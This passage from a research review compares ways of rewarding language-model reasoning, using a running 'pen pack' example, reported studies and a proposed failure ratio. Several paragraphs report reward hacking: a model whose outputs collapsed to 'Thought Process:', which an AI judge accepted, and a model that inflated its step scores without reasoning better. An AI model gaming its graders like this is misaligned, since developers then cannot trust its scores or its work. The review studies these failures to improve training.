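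A causal score can be low even when the model used its trace. If the first tenth of the trace determines the answer, cutting the trace at any later point changes nothing, and the average stays low. Yu and colleagues therefore also trained models to answer without a trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than the ones that wrote out reasoning. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. So the trace does seem to have contributed little on the low-scoring tasks.

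Outcome rewards didn't always have this effect. On the hardest problems in a standard maths collection, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the 40 tasks, both measures improved reliably only when accuracy rose by more than 50 points. A model seems to learn to use its trace when it can't do the task without one. This may also be why reasoning got worse in the image experiment, where accuracy rose by only 3 points.

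Training the model on better reasoning before outcome training also helped. On eight tasks with very low scores, Yu and colleagues trained it on a small number of worked solutions from a stronger model, without the final answers. With 64 of these solutions, causal importance reached about 0.4 after outcome training, compared with about 0.05 without them, and accuracy was also higher.

Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is true. The pen solution could score well on both because a model may really use the line about packs of 11 and a reader who follows the trace will get 4.

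### The case for outcome rewards

With outcome rewards, a program can check millions of answers without anyone labelling the steps. These rewards are also hard to game when the answer is a number. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of the right ones. An AI checker accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of the right ones. In a training run with another AI judge, 94 per cent of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

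Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In the arithmetic experiments, false rejections did much less damage than false acceptances. But these checkers check only the answer, so for a developer who wants sound reasoning, every correct answer reached by unsound reasoning is a false acceptance. In the worked example above, the checker accepts 30 per cent of the unsound solutions.

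Outcome rewards also leave a model free to find unexpected methods. A grader that reads the steps may penalise a valid method because it is unfamiliar. Ding and colleagues found that many AI graders were too critical, flagging trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. A model working on a hard problem may also need to try ideas that turn out to be wrong, and an outcome reward doesn't penalise it for these if its final answer is right. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues studied, a third of the errors behind right answers were in exploratory passages or corrected before the end.

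These advantages are greatest when answers are hard to guess and the questions vary enough that shortcuts fail. They are smaller when there are only a few possible answers. An outcome reward is a poor choice when people need the reasoning itself, as with a proof or a worked example for a pupil.

A developer can estimate the risk of rewarding flawed solutions before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from each untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. That count predicted quite well which tasks would later reward bad programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for the main model. For maths, people could grade the reasoning in a sample of solutions and compare how often sound and unsound reasoning reach the right answer. If the two rates are close, changing the questions may help more than training for longer.

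## How step and rubric rewards treat flawed but correct solutions

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the final answer alone can also reward the reasoning, using scores for individual steps, a rubric for the whole solution, or a mixture that includes the answer. Under a step reward, the pen solution can score anything from nearly 0 to nearly 1, depending on how the developer judges each step.

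### One solution, four scores

The pen solution for 40 pupils has three steps. The first is false because it relies on a misread pack size, and the other two follow correctly from it. The table shows this solution's scores under four schemes. The last column shows scores for the same reasoning with 45 pupils, where the answer is wrong.

| Scheme | Pack size is 11 | 40/11 = 3.64 | Round up to 4 | Score, 40 pupils | Score, 45 pupils |
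|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Not scored | Not scored | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Share of correct steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Human-style labels, multiplied | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Labels from continuations, lowest step | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 0 |

The share of correct steps is the same for both classes because it doesn't depend on how the error affects the answer. Some scorers compare each calculation with a reference solution instead of judging whether it follows from the previous line. They would also mark the division wrong, since 3.64 doesn't match 3.33, and the score would drop to 1/3.

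With human-style labels, people mark steps as correct or incorrect, and a process reward model learns to estimate the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities estimates the chance that the whole solution is sound, so a single step that looks clearly false can bring the score close to 0. The probabilities in the table are made up, but similar ones would also give a score near 0.

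Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with the continuation labels mentioned earlier, which count a step as good if it can still lead to the right answer. They had a model finish the solution eight times from each step and compared the results with the answer key. This gives two possible labels:

- hard label: 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0
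- soft label: the share of continuations that reach the right answer

They scored a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step. With 40 pupils, a continuation reaches the correct answer of 4 whether it keeps the false pack size of 11 or goes back to the question and uses 12. The false step therefore gets a label of nearly 1.

With 45 pupils, only continuations that go back to 12 reach the right answer. If each has a one in ten chance of doing so, the soft label averages 0.1, but the hard label is 1 in 57 per cent of cases (1 − 0.9⁸). *Math-Shepherd* trained its reward model on hard labels. The solution as a whole still scores nearly 0 because its last step gives the wrong answer, but the reward model may learn to score the misreading as a good step.

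*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses the same lenient rule to find errors faster. It has a model continue from the middle of a faulty solution, and if one continuation reaches the right answer, it looks for the error only in the second half. If the real error was in the first half and one continuation happened to recover from it, the search wrongly identifies a later step as the error.

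When developers choose where step labels come from, they also choose which errors count. Human annotators mark any false statement as an error. Continuation labeling marks a flawed step as correct if the model can still reach the right answer from that step, so it is almost as lenient as an outcome reward when the final answer is right.

### What the early comparisons found

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution. They defined this as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They then labelled that step and every later one incorrect. In the pen solution, all three steps would be labelled incorrect, including the valid division and rounding.

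Researchers compared several ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. The model attempted each problem 96 times, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one attempt.

| Training | How they selected the attempt | Wrong answers | Errors behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
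| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The models in the first two rows gave almost the same share of wrong answers, but the one trained only on final answers made far more reasoning errors when its answer was right. In one solution, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks every two days.

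The best previous system made errors in the reasoning behind 14.0 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 3.4 per cent here. But that system used a different and larger model, so the improvement doesn't measure the benefit of step labels. The model with the 3.4 per cent rate had learned from human solutions and from a reward model trained only on final answers. The 3.4 per cent figure is also uncertain, because it would be zero if an error counted only when both annotators marked it, and 6.8 per cent if one annotator was enough.

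The outcome reward model did so well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not happen in other subjects, since wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in maths but may do so more often elsewhere. Wen and colleagues' argument for outcome rewards depends on a similar condition.

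*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and 800,000 human step labels. For each problem, a reward model picked one of 1,860 solutions. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the outcome reward model and 69.6 per cent for majority voting. A flawed solution with the right answer counts as a success in these figures, so they don't measure how often the chosen reasoning was sound.

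A smaller experiment by the same team comes closer to answering that question. They trained some small outcome reward models on checks of the final answer and others on a large process reward model's verdicts on whole solutions. The models trained on the verdicts picked right answers noticeably more often. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to flawed but correct solutions, which the answer check labels as good and the large model can label as bad.

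However, to make the best use of their annotators, the researchers mostly had them label convincing solutions with wrong answers, so the labels cover relatively few flawed solutions with right answers. A model trained on these labels sees fewer examples of errors behind right answers, which may partly explain why process reward models are so bad at finding them.

Newer graders outperform these early process reward models by writing out an analysis before they label the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares graders on ProcessBench, which tests how well they find the first error in a maths solution. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels scores 56.5 out of 100. Models trained only on continuation labels score between 26.6 and 61.7. GPT-5.4 scores 79.4 with no special training,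 and the paper's own 4-billion-parameter grader scores 85.2. The graders differ in their underlying models as well as their labels, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the labels.

### A rubric for each problem

Mang and colleagues built their reward around the six types of flawed but correct solutions described earlier. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at those types. A rubric may require the solver to check that a divisor isn't zero, to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases, or to show how one step leads to the next. Each rubric also covers the choice of strategy, the calculations and the conclusion, and is supposed to accept any valid method. They dropped problems that Gemini answered incorrectly.

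Gemini then used the rubrics to score several models' solutions from 0 to 10. Mang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to predict these scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded predictions close to Gemini's. When used in training, the small model reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, writes an analysis, and gives a score that serves as the reward.

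A rubric can penalize the pen solution less than multiplying step labels does. If 2 of the rubric's 10 points were for reading the numbers correctly, the solution would lose those 2 points and earn a reward of 0.8. A developer who considers careful reading essential could assign more points to it.

The researchers used F1 to measure how well three graders found flawed solutions. F1 is high only if a grader catches most of the flawed solutions and raises few false alarms.

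| Grader | F1 |
|---|---|
| Rubric reward model | 0.693 |
| Small model given a list of the error types | 0.549 |
| Process reward model | 0.381 |

The rubric model and the process reward model each used the cut-off that gave the best result on this test, so both may do worse elsewhere. Even among solutions with a perfect rubric score of 10, 17.6 per cent were flawed, compared with 98.2 per cent of those that scored 0.

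They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on the same set of about 9,000 problems, once with outcome rewards and once with rubric rewards. Each trained model attempted every problem on the 2024 AIME 1,024 times. The share of problems with at least one attempt that had both the right answer and sound reasoning was 26.7 per cent with outcome rewards and 62.6 per cent with rubric rewards, a difference of about 11 of the competition's 30 problems.

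Part of that difference comes from reaching more correct answers, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Judged by final answers alone, the success rate was 57.9 per cent with outcome rewards and 83.9 per cent with rubric rewards. The reasoning also improved. Of the problems that each model answered correctly at least once, the share with at least one sound solution was 46 per cent with outcome rewards and 75 per cent with rubric rewards. These figures count a success if any of 1,024 attempts succeeded, and a typical attempt is much less likely to succeed.

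### More small errors, fewer jumps

The two models also made different kinds of errors behind right answers.

| Type of error | Outcome rewards | Rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported jump to the answer | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked condition, such as a zero divisor | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that didn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues see the rise in the last row as a side effect of more detailed reasoning. The model trained on rubric rewards writes longer solutions, which have more places for errors to occur. A solution that used to jump to the answer may now contain a full argument with one wrong number, which is usually an improvement.

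The extra errors don't harm someone who needs only the answer, but they can mislead anyone who relies on the working. An examiner could also consider them careless, though less serious than jumping to an answer without an argument.

Some of these errors may have occurred because the model already knew the answer. Mang and colleagues had the outcome-trained model answer without reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83 per cent of problems where the model had jumped to the answer, compared with 63 per cent of problems with other kinds of flawed solution. They suspect that the model had memorised some answers in pretraining. If so, rubric rewards may partly teach the model to write a fuller argument for an answer it already has. An error in that argument would not affect the answer, because the answer did not come from it. The counts alone can't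 settle whether this happens, but editing the steps and rerunning the model would test it.

The experiment also relies heavily on Gemini, which wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and judged whether the final solutions were sound. If Gemini tends to overlook some kind of error, the rubrics may omit it, the reward won't penalise it and the final count will miss it. But when Mang and colleagues checked Gemini's verdicts against those of human experts, they found an F1 of 0.90 and no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model, so such oversights are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

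The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the rubrics and how much from using such a strong teacher model. The paper says a comparison without rubrics would cost too much, because Gemini would need about 200 calls per problem to score every step of ten solutions. But having Gemini score each whole solution without a rubric would take only about ten calls per problem and would answer most of the question.

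### Combining the answer with the steps

The simplest hybrid is a weighted average. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on grade-school problems using the reward

R = λ × (share of steps that match the reference solution) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0)

The weight λ sets how many good steps count as much as a right answer. The table compares the pen solution, which matches one step in three, with a solution that matches two in three. The second solution uses packs of 12 and finds 3.33, but then writes 3 as its answer.

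| Weight on steps (λ) | Reward, pen solution | Reward, sound steps but wrong answer | Right answers after training | Valid reasoning, of 45 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 63.7% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 61.1% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 57.4% | Not given |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 49.3% | Not given |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 53.8% | 18 |

When λ is above 0.75, the solution with the wrong answer gets a higher reward than the pen solution. Palandye and colleagues found that a higher weight on steps generally led to more right answers, but the mixture with λ = 0.1 did worse than outcome rewards alone.

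They also write in their abstract that pure step rewards led to more valid reasoning, but the count in their table is the lowest of the three, and lower than for the untrained model, which reasoned validly in 25 of the 45 solutions. The model trained on steps alone wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves, so a model can evidently match a reference solution's numbers without reasoning well. The mixture with λ = 0.9 did best on validity, though 45 solutions are too few to be confident about the differences.

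In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) use only the outcome reward when a group of attempts at a question contains both right and wrong answers. They use step scores only when every attempt is wrong, because outcome rewards would then teach the model nothing. Before training, their smaller model got every attempt wrong on 45.6 per cent of the problems in a standard maths collection.

This design does nothing about flawed but correct solutions. If a group contains the pen solution, at least one answer is right, so the design ignores the step scores and gives that solution full reward despite its misreading. The accuracy gain also looks smaller than the reported average suggests. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points for Agrawal and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. The gain of about 12 per cent that they report averages the relative gains on six tests, and the largest of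 these, 50 per cent, came from one extra problem on the AIME.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, reward reasoning for helping another model. A planner writes out the reasoning, and a second model, the executor, uses it to produce the answer. Only the planner learns. Its reward is

R = 0.5 × E + 0.5 × Q × U

E is 1 if the executor succeeds and 0 if it fails. Q is a rubric score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1. U is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it.

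If the executor can always solve the pen problem for 40 pupils by itself, U is zero, and a plan with packs of 11 gets the same reward of 0.5 as a plan with packs of 12. If the executor succeeds a third of the time alone and every time with either plan, U is 2/3. A sound plan with a rubric score of 0.9 then gets a reward of 0.80, and the flawed one, with a score of 0.4, gets 0.63. The error therefore lowers the planner's reward only when the plan is useful. If a plan makes the executor do worse, U is negative, and a better rubric score lowers the reward.

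On programming tasks, this reward raised one pair of models' success rate to 54.9 per cent, from 52.3 per cent when the executor's success was the only reward. When Han and colleagues removed U and simply added the rubric score, the rate fell to 51.6 per cent, which suggests that reasoning that reads well doesn't always help.

The rubric scorer was probably trained on few maths solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A model created the flawed maths examples by inserting errors, with instructions to make the reasoning then lead to a wrong answer. A scorer trained on these examples could learn to treat a right answer as a sign of sound reasoning.

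Fan and colleagues train the grader itself with outcome rewards. Their grader reads a solution, writes an analysis, labels each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that prediction, yet the grader also gets better at finding faulty steps, improving from 63.8 to 77.7 on ProcessBench for one model. A version that labeled steps without writing an analysis hardly improved. Their results extend a 2022 finding by Uesato and colleagues that an outcome reward model learned to check steps.

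Fan and colleagues give a lower limit on how much the analysis must reveal about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the analysis, Z, contains about the step labels, Y, beyond what the model already represents before writing, R. The right side starts with the model's uncertainty about the outcome, D, before it writes the analysis. It then subtracts a term that depends on how often the model's final prediction is wrong, Pₑ, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain given every step label.

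Flawed but correct solutions increase the last term, because a grader that knows a step is false still can't be sure whether the answer is right. In the pen solution, a grader that notices the misreading and predicts that the answer is wrong gets no reward, while one that misses it and predicts that the answer is right gets full reward. A grader that notices the misreading and sees that rounding removes its effect on the answer is also rewarded, but no more than the one that missed it.

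The method worked less well when steps and outcomes were more loosely connected. On tasks where a model uses tools over many turns, the same grader improved by only 2.5 points. One older model got better at predicting outcomes, but its step labels improved at first and then got worse, probably because it had learned a shortcut.

### Repaired errors, unfamiliar methods and gaming

Suppose a model misreads a problem and writes that packs hold 11 pens, then corrects this to 12 and reasons soundly from there. Uesato and colleagues' labels would still mark every step from the misreading on as incorrect, and multiplying step probabilities would also give a score near zero. The model gets no credit for the correction and would have scored higher by leaving both the mistake and the correction out of its solution. This could come up often, since a third of the errors that Yeadon and colleagues found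 behind right answers were exploratory or later corrected.

Agrawal and colleagues deal with this by giving each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. If the four steps of the repaired solution score 0.02, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, their totals are 2.87, 2.85, 1.90 and 0.95. The false step gets the most credit because three good steps follow it. This method penalises repaired errors less, but it also favours early steps and long solutions whatever their quality.

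Step rewards can also penalise sound reasoning that looks unfamiliar. A scorer that matches steps to a reference solution gives no credit for a valid alternative route. Learned scorers penalise unfamiliar reasoning less directly. Agrawal and colleagues found that a strong process reward model gave low scores to many solutions with right answers, especially on harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) also notes that such models typically fail to generalise to harder maths. Mang and colleagues write their rubrics to accept any valid method, but they acknowledge that their scorer stays fixed while the model improves, so the scorer may come to undervalue new and valid reasoning.

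A model can also learn to earn higher step scores without reasoning better. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on step scores alone. On hard problems, its step scores rose quickly while its accuracy stayed almost flat. Its solutions were long, with tidy, numbered steps, but often contained basic mistakes. On easy grade-school problems, it got 31 per cent right, compared with 71 per cent for a model trained on outcomes. The damage isn't inevitable, since a 7-billion-parameter model lost less than half a point in the same comparison.

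The problem showed up when a second process reward model scored the solutions. The small model's solutions averaged 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but only 0.03 from the second one. Solutions from the gated method averaged 0.20 from the training scorer and 0.14 from the second. A developer can easily run this check, though two scorers trained on similar labels may share weaknesses.

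Agrawal and colleagues also prove that their method gives no advantage to a habit that raises or rescales all the scores for a question equally. This helps once every attempt has the habit, but a new habit usually appears in only some attempts, and those can still score above the rest of the group.

### Proofs that a program can check

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back the gaming that answer checks had removed, and proposes having a program check each step instead. The program tests whether each step produces the right kind of output. This check is hard to game but may be shallow. For example, a pack size of 11 would pass because it is a whole number.

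Formal proof checking is much stricter. The solver writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if every step follows by a permitted rule. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* gives the example of proving that A implies (B implies A). The proof assumes A and then B. Since A still holds, B implies A, and the claim follows.

The checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, so a lucky coincidence or an unsupported jump earns no reward. It also rejects a proof for a harmless error, such as a false side claim that the conclusion doesn't need, until someone removes the error.

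The statement to be proved can still be wrong, because the checker is not given the original question. If someone translates the pen problem with packs of 11, the checker will confirm that 40 pupils need 4 packs and that 45 pupils need 5. Both proofs are valid, but they answer a different problem. If the translation mistakenly includes both 11 and 12 pens per pack, the assumptions contradict each other and the checker will accept a proof of any answer, including 400 packs. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the question.

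Most written solutions aren't in a formal language. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label steps, then trains a model on those labels to check proofs in ordinary language. This avoids the cost of expert annotators and gives the labels a firmer basis than another model's predictions. But the trained grader still only predicts whether a step is valid, so it can make mistakes, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit them.

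## When a harmless error predicts later failure

A developer who penalises a flawed but correct solution is usually betting that the same flaw will lead to a wrong answer on another problem. A failure ratio would show how good that bet is:

R = P(wrong answer on a variant problem, after a flawed but correct solution) / P(wrong answer on a variant problem, after a sound and correct one)

If the ratio is 1, the flaw doesn't help the grader predict whether the model will fail the next problem. If the ratio is 5, the model fails five times as often after a flawed solution as after a sound one.

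### The ratio in the pen problem

Misreading a pack size of 12 as 11 gives the right number of packs for 45 of the class sizes from 1 to 60, but for only 20 of the 60 sizes from 61 to 120. Of the 12 class sizes that need k packs, 12 − k still get the right answer, which is 8 sizes when k is 4 and 2 when k is 10. The misreading always gives the wrong answer for classes of more than 121 pupils.

A model that misreads the pack size every time fails on 25 per cent of the smaller classes and 67 per cent of the larger ones. If a model that reads it correctly still fails 5 per cent of the time for other reasons, the failure ratio is 5 for the smaller classes and about 13 for the larger ones.

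Those figures assume that the model will misread the number again. If it does so with probability r, the ratio is

R = [r × f + (1 − r) × e] / e

where f is the failure rate with the misreading and e is the failure rate without it.

| Chance of misreading again (r) | Ratio, classes of 1 to 60 | Ratio, classes of 61 to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 5 | 13.3 |

The slip in the top row need not happen again, but the model will use the faulty method in the bottom row every time. Moving to larger classes exposes the faulty method but makes no difference to the slip.

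The trace for 40 pupils looks the same in both cases. A tester can tell the cases apart by asking the original question several more times and counting the misreadings. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) measured this kind of repeatability on a graduate economics exam. Adding an irrelevant passage to the questions lowered the share of correct answers from 62 to 49 per cent, but the models' answers stayed about as consistent as before. So the passage seems to have caused repeatable errors more than random ones.

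Anyone who reports the ratio should also give both failure rates. A ratio of 5 could mean 25 per cent against 5 per cent, or 1 per cent against 0.2 per cent, a difference few users would notice.

### Answers the model already knew

When a model jumps to the right answer without support, it may have remembered the answer. If so, it should keep getting that question right but fail when someone changes the numbers.

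The recall test by Mang and colleagues, described earlier, fits this idea. Without any reasoning, their small model had the right answer among its top 64 guesses for 83 per cent of the problems where it had jumped to the answer. Across all the problems in each of the four test collections, the figure ranged from 33 to 73 per cent.

Blind guessing can't explain this, because answers on the AIME are whole numbers below 1,000 and 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6 per cent of the time. The problems weren't easy either, since the model solved fewer than a fifth of them at the first attempt even with reasoning. Mang and colleagues therefore suspect memorisation.

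The guesses also suggest another explanation for some problems. One AIME question, whose answer is 468, concerns a triangle whose circumscribed circle has a radius of 13. Mang and colleagues list 13 guesses for it, and 12 are multiples of 13. The model seems to have been using the numbers in the question, at least roughly, and if so, it might still get close if the radius changed. Mang and colleagues tested no variant problems, so the 83 per cent doesn't show how often the model would fail on them.

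*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) turned 25 classic puzzles into 149 altered versions with different answers. The best of 11 models solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse on the altered versions, often giving the original puzzle's stock solution. Prompting the models to reason step by step helped but did not close the gap.

This is good evidence that recall can produce right answers that don't carry over. It doesn't show that a flawed trace is a sign of recall, because a model can also memorise a sound argument. A grader would pass that argument, and the model's later failure would be counted among the failures that follow sound solutions, which lowers the ratio.

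A model's training affects how much it relies on such shortcuts. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tested models on stories about what people believe and want, then changed a word or two, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer flipped. Models trained on example answers lost 17.1 and 14.1 percentage points in two comparisons. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lost 7.9 and 4.7 points, and some of those losses came from rewritten stories whose right answer was unclear. Outcome rewards can therefore produce a model that performs better on variants.

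### False claims that later steps reuse

In a long task, an error that was harmless in one step may cause a failure in the next, because the model's earlier claims remain in its context. Yeadon and colleagues found a mistake about a wave's phase that was harmless because the question asked only for the amplitude. If a follow-up question had asked about the phase, the mistake would probably have led to a wrong answer.

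*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a similar clinical case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly inferred from a patient's medicines that the patient's immune system was weak, but it assumed that the cause was HIV. The patient was taking the medicines as protection after a transplant for lymphoma. An evaluator judged the model's reasoning about managing infection to be sound, so a grader who asked only about infection would have called the error harmless. But the false premise led the model to settle on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, and to miss the more likely diagnosis, a relapse of the lymphoma.

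Errors can also lead to further mistakes when no later step relies on them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect called self-conditioning. Asking models to check their work didn't fully remove the effect. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, though this works only for tasks that don't need the older ones.

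The effect may be small for current reasoning models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises the self-conditioning research, notes that the effect did not depend on model size between 4 and 32 billion parameters, but disappeared when the models used their thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering.

Results from tasks with screenshots are less encouraging. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. In the failed attempts, more than four fifths of the reasoning built on a wrong belief. The model worked out the correct solution at some point in only 19.8 per cent of those attempts. In 36 attempts it worked out the solution and then rejected it, and in 86 per cent of these it invented an observation.

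These figures cover only failures. They show that models can defend a false belief against good evidence, but to estimate a failure ratio we would also need to know how often models with a false belief succeeded.

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) measured the share of traces with a detected failure that still reach the right answer. On a standard maths collection, the share was 40.8 per cent for thinking models and 17.8 per cent for comparable models without thinking training. On a logic test the order reversed, with 11.1 per cent for thinking models and 24.5 per cent for the others. These shares are somewhat inflated because the measure counts lucky guesses, which are right by definition, as failures.

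Planted errors can be harder to recover from. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) found that a wrong first step cut a small model's accuracy from 41 per cent to 19 or 24 per cent, depending on its training.

### Evidence from medicine

The best-known clinical figure comes from Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*. They had GPT-4 answer questions about real cancer patients' notes and explain its reasoning, and annotators marked where the reasoning first went wrong. Of the model's interpretations, 23.1 per cent contained an error of any kind, including misunderstandings of the question. Reasoning errors made up 85.4 per cent of those, or 19.7 per cent of all interpretations. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, incorrectly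 reported that the model made a reasoning error in 23 per cent of its interpretations.

Kenaston and colleagues also had two clinicians rate 487 treatment recommendations for prostate cancer without knowing which ones contained errors. Recommendations with reasoning errors were more likely to depart from treatment guidelines and got lower scores for their likely effect on patients. The researchers suggest that monitoring a model's reasoning could give early warning of unsafe advice.

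The study's results don't yet support using a harmless error to predict later failure. It looked at each error alongside the recommendation in the same response, so it shows that bad reasoning and bad advice tend to occur together. It didn't test whether a model that reaches an acceptable answer through flawed reasoning is more likely to give the next patient bad advice.

One of their error types, premature closure, means reaching an appropriate answer without enough evidence, so it is similar to a flawed but correct solution. It isn't among the three types they single out as most often linked to harm. We should expect this if the answers were appropriate, but we still don't know whether the same habit would cause harm in another case.

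*Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) presents a taxonomy of medical reasoning errors. OpenAI's o1 had answered 63 of 1,273 exam questions incorrectly, and the researchers traced those 63 to their original sources. Fourteen had lost a figure needed to answer them, and 12 had ambiguities that the publishers had since corrected. The researchers built the taxonomy from the other 37.

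The taxonomy therefore doesn't directly cover errors behind right answers. Liu and colleagues checked the sources only for questions that o1 got wrong, so some of the 1,210 questions it answered correctly may also have been missing figures. Those answers would be worth reading, because a model that correctly answers a question about a missing scan has either guessed or assumed what the scan showed.

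GPT-4 is also an old model, but newer models make some of the same errors. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* measured anchoring, in which a model fixes on an early detail and explains away later evidence. The rates were 26.4 per cent for GPT-5.1, 23.6 per cent for Grok 4, 22.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 and 6.9 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

Anchoring is a habit, so it is more likely to recur than a misread digit. But if a model anchors in only a quarter of cases, r falls between its values for a pure slip and a fixed method. r would be higher if the anchoring were concentrated in particular kinds of case.

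### When sound reasoning doesn't carry over

The failure ratio also depends on what happens after sound solutions. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) used outcome rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles. Each puzzle gave the model an output string and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and the model had to find two inputs that produce that output. They trained it on 18 functions and tested it on 6 others.

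The model was about 90 per cent accurate on new functions of the familiar kind. It worked backwards through the code, a method Pang and Wang call derivation, in 85 per cent of its traces. On three harder sets, it used derivation in fewer than half of its traces and otherwise tried whole strings one after another, often until it reached its length limit. Accuracy stayed above 80 per cent when the puzzle merely asked for more answers, but fell to 6 per cent when the input and output had different lengths.

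The model had learned the right method but didn't use it when the problems changed. Before the model had written any reasoning about the function, a simple classifier could predict from its internal activations which strategy it would use. So the model may have chosen a method according to how familiar the puzzle looked. If so, a good trace on a familiar puzzle is weak evidence of how the model will reason about an unfamiliar one.

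Pang and Wang largely repaired this by mixing in an equal number of puzzles with only one possible input. The model then used derivation almost twice as often and became much more accurate on the harder sets. When they used three times as many of these puzzles as ordinary ones, the model used derivation even more but became less accurate, because it made more mistakes carrying it out.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that models trained on example solutions abandoned the standard method when questions became harder and less familiar. Some made up a value for a hidden variable they were supposed to work out.

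Neither result shows that flawed reasoning is as reliable as sound reasoning. Pang and Wang counted everything except pure trial and error as derivation, so some of those traces may have contained mistakes, and trying every string is slow but valid. The collapse does change the denominator of the failure ratio. If a model fails 94 per cent of the time after sound solutions, the ratio can't exceed about 1.06, even if the model always fails after flawed ones. The ratio is most useful for variants that a sound solver usually gets right.

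### The nearest existing measurements

No study seems to have measured the failure ratio directly, but several have measured parts of it. *Brittlebench* (2026) reworded test questions and found that the quality of the models' reasoning fell, and that correct answers tended to come with better reasoning. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) scores contradictions between steps separately from answer consistency. Zhang's experiment with leaky tests measured what happens after a developer rewards wrong programs, not whether a wrong program predicts failure.

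In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the reasoning of nine open models on six tests, using only the tenth of each model's traces in which it was most confident. Models whose reasoning scored higher on one test tended to do better on the others, in both accuracy and reasoning. Accuracy alone misses some differences in reasoning. Two models that each got 63.6 per cent on a maths test had reasoning scores 16.5 points apart.

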